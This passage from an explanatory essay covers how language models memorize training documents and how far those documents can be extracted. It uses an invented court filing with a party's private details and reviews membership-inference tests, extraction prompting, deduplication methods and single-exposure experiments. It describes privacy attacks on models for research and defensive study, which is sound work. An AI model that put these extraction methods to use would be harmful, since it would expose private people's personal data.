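# Extracting documents that a language model saw only once in training

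## What it means for a document to be seen once and to be extractable

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large collection of web pages, books, code and public records (the corpus), and the trained model can sometimes reproduce parts of the corpus word for word. Prompting a model to do this is called training-data extraction. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) extracted several hundred passages from GPT-2, an early public model from OpenAI, including one person's name, postal address, e-mail address, phone number and fax number.

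Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models reproduce text with hundreds of copies in the corpus far more often than text with only a few. That leaves open how often they reproduce a singleton document, which is one whose text occurs once in the training data, under some stated standard of what counts as the same text. Much of what people would least like a model to reproduce is probably of this kind, such as a private person's court papers, which may appear on only one page, while a software licence appears on thousands.

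In an invented example, a party to a civil suit files a motion about 3,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The motion includes the party's full name, home address and medical diagnosis. One public docket site posts it, no other site copies it, and a web crawler fetches it once for a company that is about to train a model.

### From a page of text to a change in the model

Software first splits the filing into tokens. Carlini and colleagues found that fifty tokens averaged about 25 words in the training data for GPT-Neo, a family of open models. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. To produce text, the software picks a token using those probabilities, appends it and repeats the process. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random, with more probable tokens coming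 up more often.

Training scores the model with the same probabilities. For each token in the filing, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss on the whole filing is the sum of these losses, which researchers often divide by the filing's length. For example, if a token begins a rare surname and the model gave it a probability of 1 in 1,000, the loss on that token is 6.9. At a probability of 1 in 100 the loss is 4.6, and at a probability of 1 it is zero.

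The training program groups texts into batches and, once per batch, changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities. In its simplest form, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, write out for image classifiers, the step is

θ(new) = θ(old) − η · Σ ∇ℓ(x)

Here θ stands for the weights and ℓ(x) for the loss on a text x, and the sum runs over the batch. The gradient ∇ℓ(x) is the direction in weight space that raises that loss fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss. The learning rate η is a small constant that keeps each step short. The filing contributes one term to one such sum. The other texts in the batch contribute their own terms, some of which move the weights in other directions, and all the later batches then change the weights further.

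An epoch is one full pass over the corpus. Pretraining, the long first stage, commonly consists of just one epoch, as *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) notes. In that case, the model trains on a single copy of the filing only once, which is called one exposure. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) puts the training data of Meta's Llama 3 models at 15 trillion tokens, and the filing's 3,000 tokens would be one part in five billion of that. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller, chosen set of texts, such as questions with good answers.

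### Four outcomes of training on the filing

Training on the filing could have any of four outcomes. The model's loss on the filing could be lower than it would otherwise have been. Someone could tell from the model's behaviour that the filing was in the training data. They could recover its wording from the model, or they could get a fact from it, such as the diagnosis, in different words.

Lower loss is the weakest of these four, and it best fits the word "memorization". Lower loss means that the model gives the text a higher probability than it would have without training on it. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists this with-and-without comparison as counterfactual memorization, one of about ten definitions in use. People who loosely say that a model "memorized" a document can mean any of the four, and none guarantees the next.

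Training on a text can lower a model's loss on it without making the text detectable as training data. Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Carlini and colleagues define it as a game in which a challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the other player a text from the training set or a new one of the same kind. The other player can query the model and must say whether the text was in the training set. The simplest strategy is to answer "training text" whenever the loss is below some cutoff.

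The usual score for such a test is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the test ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An AUC means little unless the two groups of texts are otherwise alike. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports an AUC of about 0.94 on one speech dataset, but a classifier with no access to the model reached 0.998 using only the acoustics of the recordings.

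Wei and colleagues avoided that problem by choosing at random which texts to insert. They added book passages, biographies and test questions to the pretraining data of their own models, each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. On their largest model, with 8 billion weights and 500 billion training tokens, they ran four membership tests on each of the three kinds of text. For texts inserted 256 times, most of the twelve AUCs are exactly 1. For texts inserted once, all twelve lie between 0.52 and 0.58, slightly above chance, which is consistent with a slight average drop in loss. That drop is almost no help in judging whether a model trained on a particular text, because texts differ in predictability far more than one exposure shifts any of them. A model can have a higher loss on an eccentric motion it trained on than on a motion full of standard phrases that it never saw.

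A membership test can correctly detect that a model trained on a text without recovering the text itself. Hayes and colleagues used a much stronger test that also takes much more compute. They trained 128 extra models, each on a random half of a pool of texts, and recorded how the loss on each text differed between the models that had trained on it and those that had not. They used those differences to judge which texts had been in the training data of a target model with 140 million weights, trained for one epoch. Of the 1,000 texts that the test flagged most confidently, 713 had been in the target's training data, compared with about 500 expected from guessing.

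They then checked whether the model would reproduce those texts. Given the first 50 tokens of a text, the target model assigned the true next 50 a probability of at most about 1 in 100,000, so it would take about 230,000 attempts to have a better than 90% chance of generating them at least once. The model is very small by current standards, and a larger one might well have reproduced more. A text can be detectable as training data without being extractable because a membership test can add up small effects of training over the whole text, while greedy decoding needs the right token to be the most probable at every step. If training raises the probability of the rare surname from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the loss on that token falls by 2.3, but the surname is still far from being the most probable next token.

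A genuine extraction shows that the text was in the training data, though a text can be in the training data without being extractable, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) argues.

### Two definitions for getting the wording

The standard test is discoverable extraction. A tester splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether greedy decoding returns the true suffix, commonly 50 tokens long. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, the prompt is the text that precedes a phone number in the training data, and the test succeeds if the model's most likely continuation is that number. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that this test gives a yes or no for a single query. Someone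 who may try the same prompt many times needs to know how probable the suffix is.

The GPT-2 study introduced the other definition, k-eidetic memorization. A string is extractable if some prompt exists for which it is the model's most likely continuation. It is k-eidetic memorized if it is extractable and appears in at most k training documents, and a smaller k makes a stronger case. Because k counts documents rather than occurrences, if the filing repeats the party's address six times and no other document contains it, the address still has k = 1. The count also ignores epochs. GPT-2's developers made about twelve passes over their corpus, so a string on a single page had about twelve exposures. Since any prompt will do, the definition also allows a prompt that contains the string and asks the model to repeat it. Carlini and colleagues kept to short prompts to avoid this.

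### Getting the fact

A model can learn to reproduce a document's wording without being able to answer questions about its facts, or the reverse. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, with one six-sentence entry per person and the facts always in the same order. After hundreds of passes, the models could predict the first token of each fact from the preceding text more than 99% of the time. But after fine-tuning on questions and answers about half of the people, they answered 9.7% of questions about the other half correctly. When each person had five entries with varied wording and shuffled sentences, that accuracy rose to 96.6%.

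They also found a reason by training simple classifiers on the models' internal states. In the single-entry models, a classifier could read a person's employer only at the token just before the employer's name. Right after the person's name, it got the employer about 1% of the time. The models had tied the employer to the sequence of facts before it instead of to the person.

For the filing, this suggests that someone who can supply the preceding paragraph might get the diagnosis, while someone who asks about the party by name gets nothing useful. Legal style may widen the gap. A motion typically names the party in its caption and uses "Plaintiff" from then on. In the biography experiments, repeating the full name in every sentence was one of the changes that made facts easier to obtain. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) tests separately for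 the exact sequence, the same fact in a paraphrased sentence, and a conclusion that requires combining several sentences. If the filing never puts the name and illness in one sentence, linking them falls under the third test.

A model can also reveal a fact from a training document without reproducing the document's wording. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a model that is trained on a sentence stating John Smith's phone number and later produces a different sentence about calling Smith on that number. A test for matching text would miss this. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) tested for the effect with documents about made-up events, so that models could not have learned the facts elsewhere. After training on the documents, existing models answered more questions about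 the events. Varied documents helped more than bare lists of facts, and the conditions that favoured answering questions were not always those that favoured verbatim reproduction. Kirchenbauer and colleagues caution that some of the gain may come from the general character of the fictional material rather than from individual facts. Their models, like Allen-Zhu and Li's, saw the material many times, so the experiments show that factual recall and verbatim reproduction can occur separately, but provide little evidence of how often either follows a single exposure.

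### Three people who want the filing

What someone can extract from a model depends on the information they already have. A paralegal might have the filing's opening page and want the rest. An employer might know only the party's name and want to learn about the party's health. A researcher might have no particular target, and instead randomly sample a large amount of text from the model and look for anything that seems real and private.

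The paralegal can run the discoverable-extraction test unchanged, and a longer opening helps. On a sample that deliberately over-represented duplicated text, Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of suffixes from a model with 6 billion weights using 50 tokens of prefix, and 65% using 450. Extraction is harder for the employer. Wei and colleagues tested whether they could extract single facts from their inserted biographies, using prompts that ranged from all the text before the missing fact, through a short introduction, to the name alone. On an 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, the prompts with the most context came close to 100% accuracy for biographies inserted 16 times, and the name alone did much worse. Results also differed between kinds of fact in the same biography, so the filing's address and its diagnosis may not be equally extractable.

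Extraction is difficult in this case because the model has to produce part of the filing without a prompt pointing to it, and the researcher has to recognise the text as real. Carlini and colleagues worked without such prompts on GPT-2, and chose as candidates the samples to which GPT-2 gave an unusually high probability compared with a second model.

The main question is what each of these people could get, and with what probability, from a model whose corpus held the filing once. Average memorization rates do not answer it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, memorized at least 1% of its training data, but that figure covers both text with hundreds of copies and text with one. The amount memorized can also vary widely between documents from the same part of a corpus. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues,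 2026) measured how much Llama 3.1 70B had memorized of whole books from a single dataset. It counted a passage as memorized if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in a comparable book from after the training cutoff. By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, though only 12.3% of the book would reliably come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts per passage. Only one passage of *Killer Instinct*, a thriller, met the same standard for memorization.

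Average scores for membership tests have the same weakness, which Carlini and colleagues illustrate with two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first is dangerous to the people it identifies, while the second is practically useless.

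Even an extraction rate for the filing alone could mislead. Its 3,000 tokens make 60 consecutive 50-token passages, and the diagnosis may take up a few tokens in one of them. A model that returned the other 59 passages would score 98% without revealing the diagnosis, while a model that returned only the passage containing it would score under 2%.

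## How many times the model really sees a document, and what deduplication changes

The invented filing had one copy on one docket site, and training made one pass over the corpus, so the model saw the filing once. For a real filing, the number of copies and the number of exposures are both hard to determine. A developer who searches the corpus for the filing's exact text will miss a copy with different page headers. With a correct count of copies, the developer also needs to know how often the training program uses each one.

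### How a court filing gets into a corpus

Some filings reach a corpus through a web crawl and others through ready-made legal collections. *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) compiles about 256 gigabytes of legal and administrative text from 35 sources. One source, CourtListener, is a free site for US court records. It supplied about 4.5 million judicial opinions (about 10 billion words) and about 2 million docket entries and filings (about 7 billion words). The filings include briefs, exhibits and interim rulings, and go back only to 2018 because the site limits how fast anyone can download them.

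In US federal civil cases, court rules keep details such as dates of birth and identity or account numbers out of published records. The other details of a case are public unless a judge seals them. Henderson and colleagues also ran a filter for Social Security numbers. Neither the rules nor the filter would normally remove the party's name, home address or diagnosis.

Extra copies can come from many places. CourtListener and the original docket site may both host the motion, and a crawler may fetch both copies. The other side's brief may quote a page of it. The party that filed it may attach it as an exhibit to a later motion.

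Much of the filing is also standard wording that its author did not write. The certificate of service and the paragraph on the legal standard may appear almost word for word in thousands of other motions. The party's name, the address, the dates and the account of the illness make the filing unique. If someone splits the filing into 60 passages of 50 tokens each, some may appear thousands of times in the corpus and others only once. A model that reproduces the paragraph on the legal standard may have learned it entirely from other people's motions.

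### Removing exact repeats

The simplest form of deduplication compares whole documents. Software computes a hash of each document, a short number that is the same for identical texts, and keeps one document per hash. A single extra space changes the hash, so this method catches only exact copies.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) searched for repeated passages inside documents instead. Comparing every passage with every other would take far too long, so they used a suffix array. The software joins all the documents into one long sequence and sorts every position in it by the text that starts there. In the word "banana", the text from the second letter onwards is "anana" and the text from the fourth is "ana". Alphabetical order puts these two next to each other, and the opening they share, "ana", occurs twice in the word. The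 software goes through the sorted list once, comparing neighbours, and marks any two that start with the same 50 or more tokens. It then deletes the shared passage from one of the two documents.

If the filing's paragraph on the legal standard also appears in another motion, the deduplication software may cut it from the filing. The private details, such as the name, address and diagnosis, stay because they have no match elsewhere.

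The method misses any repeat shorter than 50 tokens, such as an address that appears in two unrelated documents. It also misses long copies with frequent small differences. If a second site holds a scan of the motion, and the text-recognition software misread one token in every twenty, no run of 50 tokens matches the original, so the whole second copy stays in the training data.

### Finding near-duplicates

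To find copies with small differences, Lee and colleagues used MinHash, which compares documents by the runs of five consecutive tokens they contain. The similarity of two documents, called the Jaccard index, is the number of distinct runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs that appear in either, so identical texts score 1.

Computing this for every pair in a large corpus is impossible, so the software estimates it. It passes the runs through hash functions and keeps only the smallest results, 9,000 numbers per document. The chance that two documents agree on any one of these numbers equals their Jaccard index, s. The software puts the numbers into 450 groups of 20, and treats two documents as a possible match if all 20 agree in at least one group. The probability of that is

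P = 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The probability rises steeply with s, from about 0.04% at s = 0.5 to about 30% at 0.7 and over 99% at 0.8. The software then computes the edit similarity of each possible match. It divides the number of token edits needed to turn one document into the other by the length of the longer document, and subtracts the result from 1. Pairs with an edit similarity above 0.8 count as duplicates.

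Small changes lower the Jaccard index quickly, because each changed token alters five runs. If a second copy of the 3,000-token filing differs in 60 scattered tokens, or 2%, the index is about 0.82 and the software almost certainly flags the pair. If it differs in 150, or 5%, the index falls to 0.60 and the chance of a flag is about 1.6%. Those two copies have an edit similarity of 0.95, far above the cutoff, but the software would rarely reach the step that computes it. Both methods would therefore usually miss the bad scan, which has one misread token in twenty.

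MinHash also misses quotations. A long brief that reproduces one page of the filing shares only a small fraction of its runs with the filing, though the suffix array would find the page if the quotation is exact. Near-duplicate removal can also delete a document that has no copy. If two people fill in the same court form, and the form's own text makes up 90% of each filing, the software may treat the two filings as one document. If it does, it keeps only one of them, and the other person's details never reach the model. The near-duplicates that Lee and colleagues found on the web were often of this sort, such as flight advertisements that differed only in the cities and dates.

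### What deduplication did to models' output

Lee and colleagues tried both methods on C4, a corpus of 360 million web documents. Its makers had already removed repeated paragraphs, but one 61-word sentence about wedding design still occurred 61,036 times. Near-duplicates made up 3.04% of C4's documents, and repeated 50-token passages accounted for 7.18% of its tokens. In a corpus of news articles, where several sites often carry the same story, the figures were 13.63% and 19.4%.

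They then trained three models with 1.5 billion weights each, one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated passages. They sampled 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt, and counted a token as copied if it was part of a run of 50 tokens that also occurs in the training data.

| Training data | Copied tokens after one epoch | After two epochs |
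|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

After one epoch, the two models trained on deduplicated data copied at most a tenth as much as the model trained on the original corpus, and they predicted new text equally well. Copying rose in both during the second epoch, as expected if they saw each remaining document again, but it fell in the model trained on the original corpus. With only one run per corpus, we can't tell how much of either change was due to chance.

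Lee and colleagues prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of training documents. When a document had duplicates, the model trained on the original C4 closely matched the true continuation over 40% of the time. The other two models did so less often, but they also copied more from documents with duplicates in the original corpus than from unique ones. Carlini and colleagues tested the same three models and suggest that any deduplication method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some repeats.

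In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) counted how many times each 100-character string occurred in the training data of several models with between 117 million and 1.5 billion weights. They then sampled text from the models without prompts and estimated how often each string would appear in a sample as large as the training data. A string with ten copies appeared about 1,000 times as often as a string with one, rather than the ten times expected if models generated strings in proportion to their copies. In a small model, doubling the number of epochs roughly tripled the rate at which it generated training strings, regardless of how many copies they had.

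They also compared two of Lee and colleagues' models, taking a million samples from each. The model trained on the original C4 produced 1,427,212 different 400-character strings from its training data. The model trained without repeated passages produced 68,090, about a twentieth as many. This comparison adds little independent support for the tenfold reduction, because it measures the same models in another way.

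The training strings that the model still reproduced after deduplication were about as easy to recognise as before. The best of three membership tests separated them from newly composed text with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the model trained on the original corpus. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that such strings may be unusual in some way that makes them easier to recognise. In a separate experiment on a model with 345 million weights, all three tests performed close to chance on generated strings with a single copy in the training data. But at a cutoff that wrongly flagged one new string in 1,000, the best test still identified about 10% of these strings.

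### Deduplicating, then repeating on purpose

Developers of open models now routinely combine these methods. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) first removes documents with identical hashes, then finds candidate pairs with MinHash, then checks them by edit distance. It compares documents across all sources, so it can match a copy from a web crawl with one from a legal collection. To save time, the developers sometimes skip the edit-distance check for very long documents and highly repetitive groups, and accept that some documents will be wrongly removed.

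A model may see a document more than once even when its training corpus has been deduplicated, because developers often repeat the sources they value most. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes another open model, names control over this repetition as the most important benefit of removing near-duplicates. When several copies of a document exist, the model's developers prefer to keep one from a curated source over one from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

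*Olmo 3* (2025) lists how many documents were in its data pool and how many went into the main training mix. The pool held 21.4 million web pages on mathematics, and the mix held 95.5 million, so the average page appeared about four and a half times. Code files appeared about three times each, and scientific papers from one archive a little over twice. The main training run was about one epoch over this mix, but a reader who took that to mean one exposure per document would underestimate the exposures of an average mathematics page by a factor of more than four.

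By contrast, at least two-thirds of the ordinary web pages in the pool never entered the main run. The pool held 9.67 billion documents from Common Crawl, and the mix held only 3.15 billion. The model might never have seen a filing that a crawler fetched once. The developers also repeated text according to its quality, so some of the included pages may have appeared several times.

*GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) points out that OpenAI already repeated the high-quality parts of GPT-3's training data, when training for a single epoch was becoming standard practice. Deduplication does not remove the incentive to repeat data. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), small models with only 100 million unique tokens reached their lowest loss at 59 epochs, with or without extra deduplication.

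### How much a near-copy counts

If near-copies survive deduplication, anyone counting exposures has to decide how much each near-copy counts. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured this in *The mosaic memory of large language models*. They wrote 100-token canaries, artificial texts inserted into training data to measure memorization, and continued the training of four small models on data that contained each canary along with altered versions of it. They then ran a membership test on the original canary and worked out how many exact copies would have produced the same AUC. They divided that number by the number of versions to get the value of one altered version, where an exact copy has a value of 1.

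With 10 of the 100 tokens replaced, a version was worth 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, depending on the model. With half the tokens replaced, it was still worth 0.13 to 0.19. In one model, inserting a random token after every 20 tokens reduced the value only to 0.83. Altered versions helped to a similar degree when the team tested whether the models would reproduce the canaries approximately.

On this scale, the bad scan of the filing would probably count as more than 0.6 of a copy, even though neither deduplication method would remove it. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) had found much the same gap in *Mosaic Memory*, where they fine-tuned a model on books with hidden canaries. Ten exact copies gave an AUC of 0.90, ten versions with four tokens changed in each gave 0.87, and a single copy gave 0.59. Four well-spaced changes in 100 tokens leave no shared run of 50 tokens.

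Paraphrasing reduces the effect much more than light edits do. When other language models paraphrased the canaries, each paraphrase had only 0.13 to 0.34 times the effect of an exact copy, and those that kept more of the original phrases had a larger effect. Imperial College London's summary of the study, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, describes "partially modified or reworded" text as contributing nearly as much as exact copies, which is fair for light edits but too strong for paraphrases. The experiments used models with at most about 3 billion weights, and Shilov and colleagues note that larger models trained from scratch might retain more of the meaning.

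They also looked for near-copies in SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens from which its makers had already removed near-duplicate documents. They took 100 passages that each had about 1,000 exact copies and searched for variants. Besides its exact copies, the average passage had about 4,000 variants within 14 edits. Removing every variant that shared a 50-token run with the original would still have left about 2,500 within 20 edits. Some of the variants were Wikipedia articles on French communes, all written from one template. These counts are a fair guide to the filing's standard paragraphs but a poor one to its account of the illness, because they come from text with many copies and the team did not expect a random passage to have many variants.

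A model trained on near-copies of a text can even reproduce the text when the corpus does not contain it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* warns against defining training data only by matching runs of tokens. If a developer searches for the filing, finds no long match and reports that the model never trained on it, the report could be correct about the exact text but misleading about what the model can produce.

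### Six exposures for the filing

Suppose that the filing has three copies in the corpus. The original docket site holds one, and a second site holds an exact mirror. The third is in a legal collection, where a stamp with the case number runs across the top of each page. The developer trains for two epochs, so the model has three times two, or six, exposures to the filing. The total then depends on what the developer does to the corpus beforehand:

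| Preparation of the corpus | Copies left | Uses of each per epoch | Epochs | Exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Exact matching of whole documents | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Exact matching and MinHash | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Exact matching and MinHash, then legal sources used three times | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The last row assumes that the developer keeps the copy from the curated legal collection, as K2-V2's developers would. Deduplication works perfectly in this case, but the filing still has as many exposures as before. If the developer deduplicates each source separately, all three copies remain, because no source contains two of them.

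Some details are also repeated within the document. If the filing gives the address six times, six exposures to the filing mean 36 occurrences of the address. The model probably learns less from the later mentions than from the first, since it can predict them by copying from earlier in the same text.

An exposure can also cover less than the whole document. Lee and colleagues trained on sequences of at most 512 tokens and took random extracts from longer documents, so the model might see only about a sixth of the filing in one exposure. The whole filing would fit in one of Olmo 3's 8,192-token sequences.

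### The copy that stays

At best, deduplication leaves one copy of the filing, which still holds the name, the address and the diagnosis. Lee and colleagues say that deduplication is not enough to protect things like medical records, which they think should never be in training data.

Deduplication also doesn't remove other documents that contain the same facts. The judge's opinion may describe the illness, the other side's brief may dispute it, and a local newspaper may report it. These texts share few long phrases with the motion, so neither the suffix array nor MinHash identifies them as duplicates. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, treat facts as a separate kind of memorization because many different wordings can carry the same fact. They add that a capable model can combine statements from different documents. If a docket entry links the party's name to a case number, and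 an opinion links the case number to the diagnosis, the model might connect the name to the diagnosis even if no document states both.

These other documents may matter more than exact copies to someone who wants the facts and not the wording. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, models answered questions about a person far better after training on varied texts than on one fixed text. If the same holds for a handful of court documents seen only a few times, the employer who knows only the party's name would learn more from a model trained on an opinion, a brief and a news story that each describe the illness in different words than from one trained on three identical copies of the motion.

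## What a single exposure leaves in the model

If the corpus contains one copy of the filing and the developer makes one pass over the corpus, the model trains on the filing in only one of many thousands of steps. Simple algebra gives a rough estimate of how much that step lowers the loss on the filing. Experiments are needed to determine how much of that reduction remains after the later steps.

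### The effect of one step

Training programs usually average the gradients in a batch instead of adding them up, so with B texts in the batch the step is

θ(new) = θ(old) − (η/B) · Σ g(j)

where g(j) is the gradient of the loss on text j. Write g for the filing's own gradient. Over a short step, the loss on the filing changes by about the dot product of g and the change in the weights (multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry, then add up the results). Separating the filing's own contribution gives

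change in loss ≈ −(η/B) · ‖g‖² − (η/B) · Σ g · g(j)

where the sum now covers only the other texts in the batch. ‖g‖² is the sum of the squares of g's entries. It can't be negative, so the filing's own term always lowers its loss. The other terms can go either way. Another motion with the same paragraph on the legal standard pushes the weights in a similar direction and makes that paragraph more probable, while a text on an unrelated subject has a dot product near zero.

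When memorization is defined by comparing models trained with and without the filing, only the filing's own term counts, because the model would have trained on the other texts anyway. That term is inversely proportional to the batch size, so at the same learning rate it is 128 times smaller in a batch of 1,024 texts than in a batch of 8. Developers often raise the learning rate when they use larger batches, which restores part of the effect.

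The formula assumes that g barely changes during the step. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) makes the formula exact by averaging the text's gradient along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. It also extends the formula to AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer common in language model training.

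### What Adam changes

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight. One, m, averages the recent gradients, and the other, v, averages their squares. Leaving out some small corrections, each weight changes by

−η · m / √v

AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the equation that Eichin and colleagues derive, the change in a text's loss is therefore the sum of contributions from the text itself, the rest of the batch, gradients carried over from earlier batches, and weight decay.

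Because m averages over many steps, the filing's gradient takes effect gradually. This carry-over from one step to the next is called momentum. With the usual setting, 10% of the gradient enters the first step, 9% the second and 8.1% the third, and about 93% has entered after 25 steps.

Dividing by √v means that a gradient's size matters only relative to recent gradients on the same weight. Even a modest gradient from the filing can therefore change a weight a lot if other texts rarely move it.

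Adam also reduces the effect of batch size, B. When most of the batch gradient is random variation between batches, √v shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√B. The filing's own term in the update then falls with 1/√B instead of 1/B, so increasing the batch from 8 texts to 1,024 makes that term about 11 times smaller.

### Sequences injected once

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) directly tested the effect of a single exposure in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They used two Pythia models, with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion weights, each saved after 80,000 training steps. Pythia is a family of open models with public training data and many saved checkpoints. The researchers collected texts that had appeared online after Pythia's training data cutoff, from Wikipedia, BBC News, GitHub, academic papers and novels, and checked that no text shared more than 50 characters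 in a row with that data.

They then put a 224-token text into one batch, continued training on ordinary data for 200 steps, and tested the model every 10 steps. They did this with 16 texts, and again with the tokens of each text in random order. In each test, they prompted the model with every stretch of 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens from the text and recorded the longest correct continuation any prompt produced under greedy decoding.

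The reproduced stretch became much shorter as the batch grew from 8 sequences to 32 and 128. It was longest 25 to 100 steps after the exposure, which Huang and colleagues attribute to momentum. Momentum explains the start of that range better than the end, since the optimizer has applied over 99% of the exposure's gradient after 50 steps. With a batch of 128, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 12 ± 3.7 tokens at the peak. Models reproduced 5 ± 1 tokens of shuffled text, regardless of batch or model size.

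Twelve tokens is far fewer than the 50 in the usual test, but enough to contain a street address or a diagnosis. However, the best continuation probably comes from a predictable part of the text. In a related experiment with a smaller Pythia model, a copy that had never trained on the injected texts could predict about a quarter of the tokens that the trained copy reproduced.

The text made up one part in 128 of its batch in the experiment, but it would have made up only about one part in 9,400 of a real pretraining batch for Pythia, since the text was 224 tokens long and Pythia's batches held 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each. Huang and colleagues conclude that at this batch size, a model with fewer than 6.9 billion weights is extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary sequence verbatim from one exposure.

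### Rare sequences that models reproduce anyway

Models do sometimes reproduce sequences that seem to occur only once in their training data. To see why, Huang and colleagues sampled a million 128-token passages from Pythia's corpus. The larger model could reproduce at least 32 tokens in a row from about 9,000 of them. They estimated how common a sample of these were, and examined by hand the 6% that were rarest. They sorted them into four types:

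| Type | Share | What the text is like |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Fixed wording in which the prompt usually supplies the parts that vary |
| Variation | 21% | A version of a common text with different spacing, punctuation or wording |
| Induction | 17% | A pattern that continues itself, such as a numbered list |
| Composition | 8% | Common phrases joined by a rule that the prompt makes clear |

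Huang and colleagues give the example of a passage from a legal text that quotes Rule 702, the US federal rule on expert testimony. Its line breaks make the exact string rare, although the rule itself is common. Another example is a table in which each row adds one to the numbers in the row above. In such cases, a checkpoint from before the model reached the sequence could often already produce it or something close to it. They therefore call single-exposure verbatim memorization an "illusion".

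### How far the "illusion" reaches

The annotation explains most apparent cases but can't rule out a small number of real ones. Huang and colleagues examined about 150 sequences (6% of a sample of 2,500). Even if none of the 150 was a real case, real cases could make up as much as 2% of such sequences. That would be about one in 100,000 passages, or more than 10,000 passages in a corpus of 200 billion tokens, so a few people's text could still leak even if the effect is generally an illusion.

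The injection experiment has a similar limit. Its 16 texts are enough to measure a typical result, but if 1% of documents were unusually easy to memorize, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 85% of the time. The test also counts only exact wording under greedy decoding, so it could miss that a model had become more likely to produce the diagnosis or to state it in other words.

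The negative result is stronger because the set-up made memorization easier than in real pretraining. The batches were smaller, the sequences were shorter, and the learning rate was about twice what Pythia used at that stage.

The optimizer's effect is harder to judge, because it could have made the result either too high or too low. Huang and colleagues started this experiment with a fresh AdamW, whose running averages were empty. In the first step, AdamW therefore divides each gradient by its own absolute size, so nearly every weight moves by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. The injected text was in that first batch, so it may have had an unusually large effect. But in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang and colleagues found low gains from single exposures after restarting the optimizer in one experiment, and attributed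 this to unstable training in the early steps.

The biggest gap in the evidence is model size. Kirchenbauer and colleagues summarise the wider literature as showing that larger models memorize more and need fewer repetitions. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) again found that memorizing text took a non-trivial number of repetitions, but its models had only 3 billion weights.

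In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) show that a model can in principle memorize a sequence from one exposure. They trained models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 zeros and ones, some shown far more often than others. Halfway through, they replaced all the sequences with new ones. Accuracy dropped to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start. Practice at memorizing had made the models better at it, and larger models improved more. After the switch, the largest one-layer model, with 57 million weights, memorized some sequences from a single exposure.

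Those sequences carry about as much information as real text. At a loss of 2 nats per token, a 50-token passage carries about 144 bits. But other conditions were much more favourable to memorization. The models did nothing except memorize, the learning rate was ten times the one in Huang and colleagues' experiment, and a sequence counted as memorized at 90% accuracy. A language model must also learn grammar, facts and code, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether that competition strengthens or weakens the effect. Evidence on whether larger models memorize faster is mixed for actual language models. Eichin and colleagues did not find that larger Pythia models memorized faster, but did find that the larger models forgot less.

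None of these experiments tests a single exposure in a language model as large as those companies now deploy. The result is fairly strong for typical text in models below 7 billion weights, but extending it to models many times larger would be a guess.

### How the gain fades

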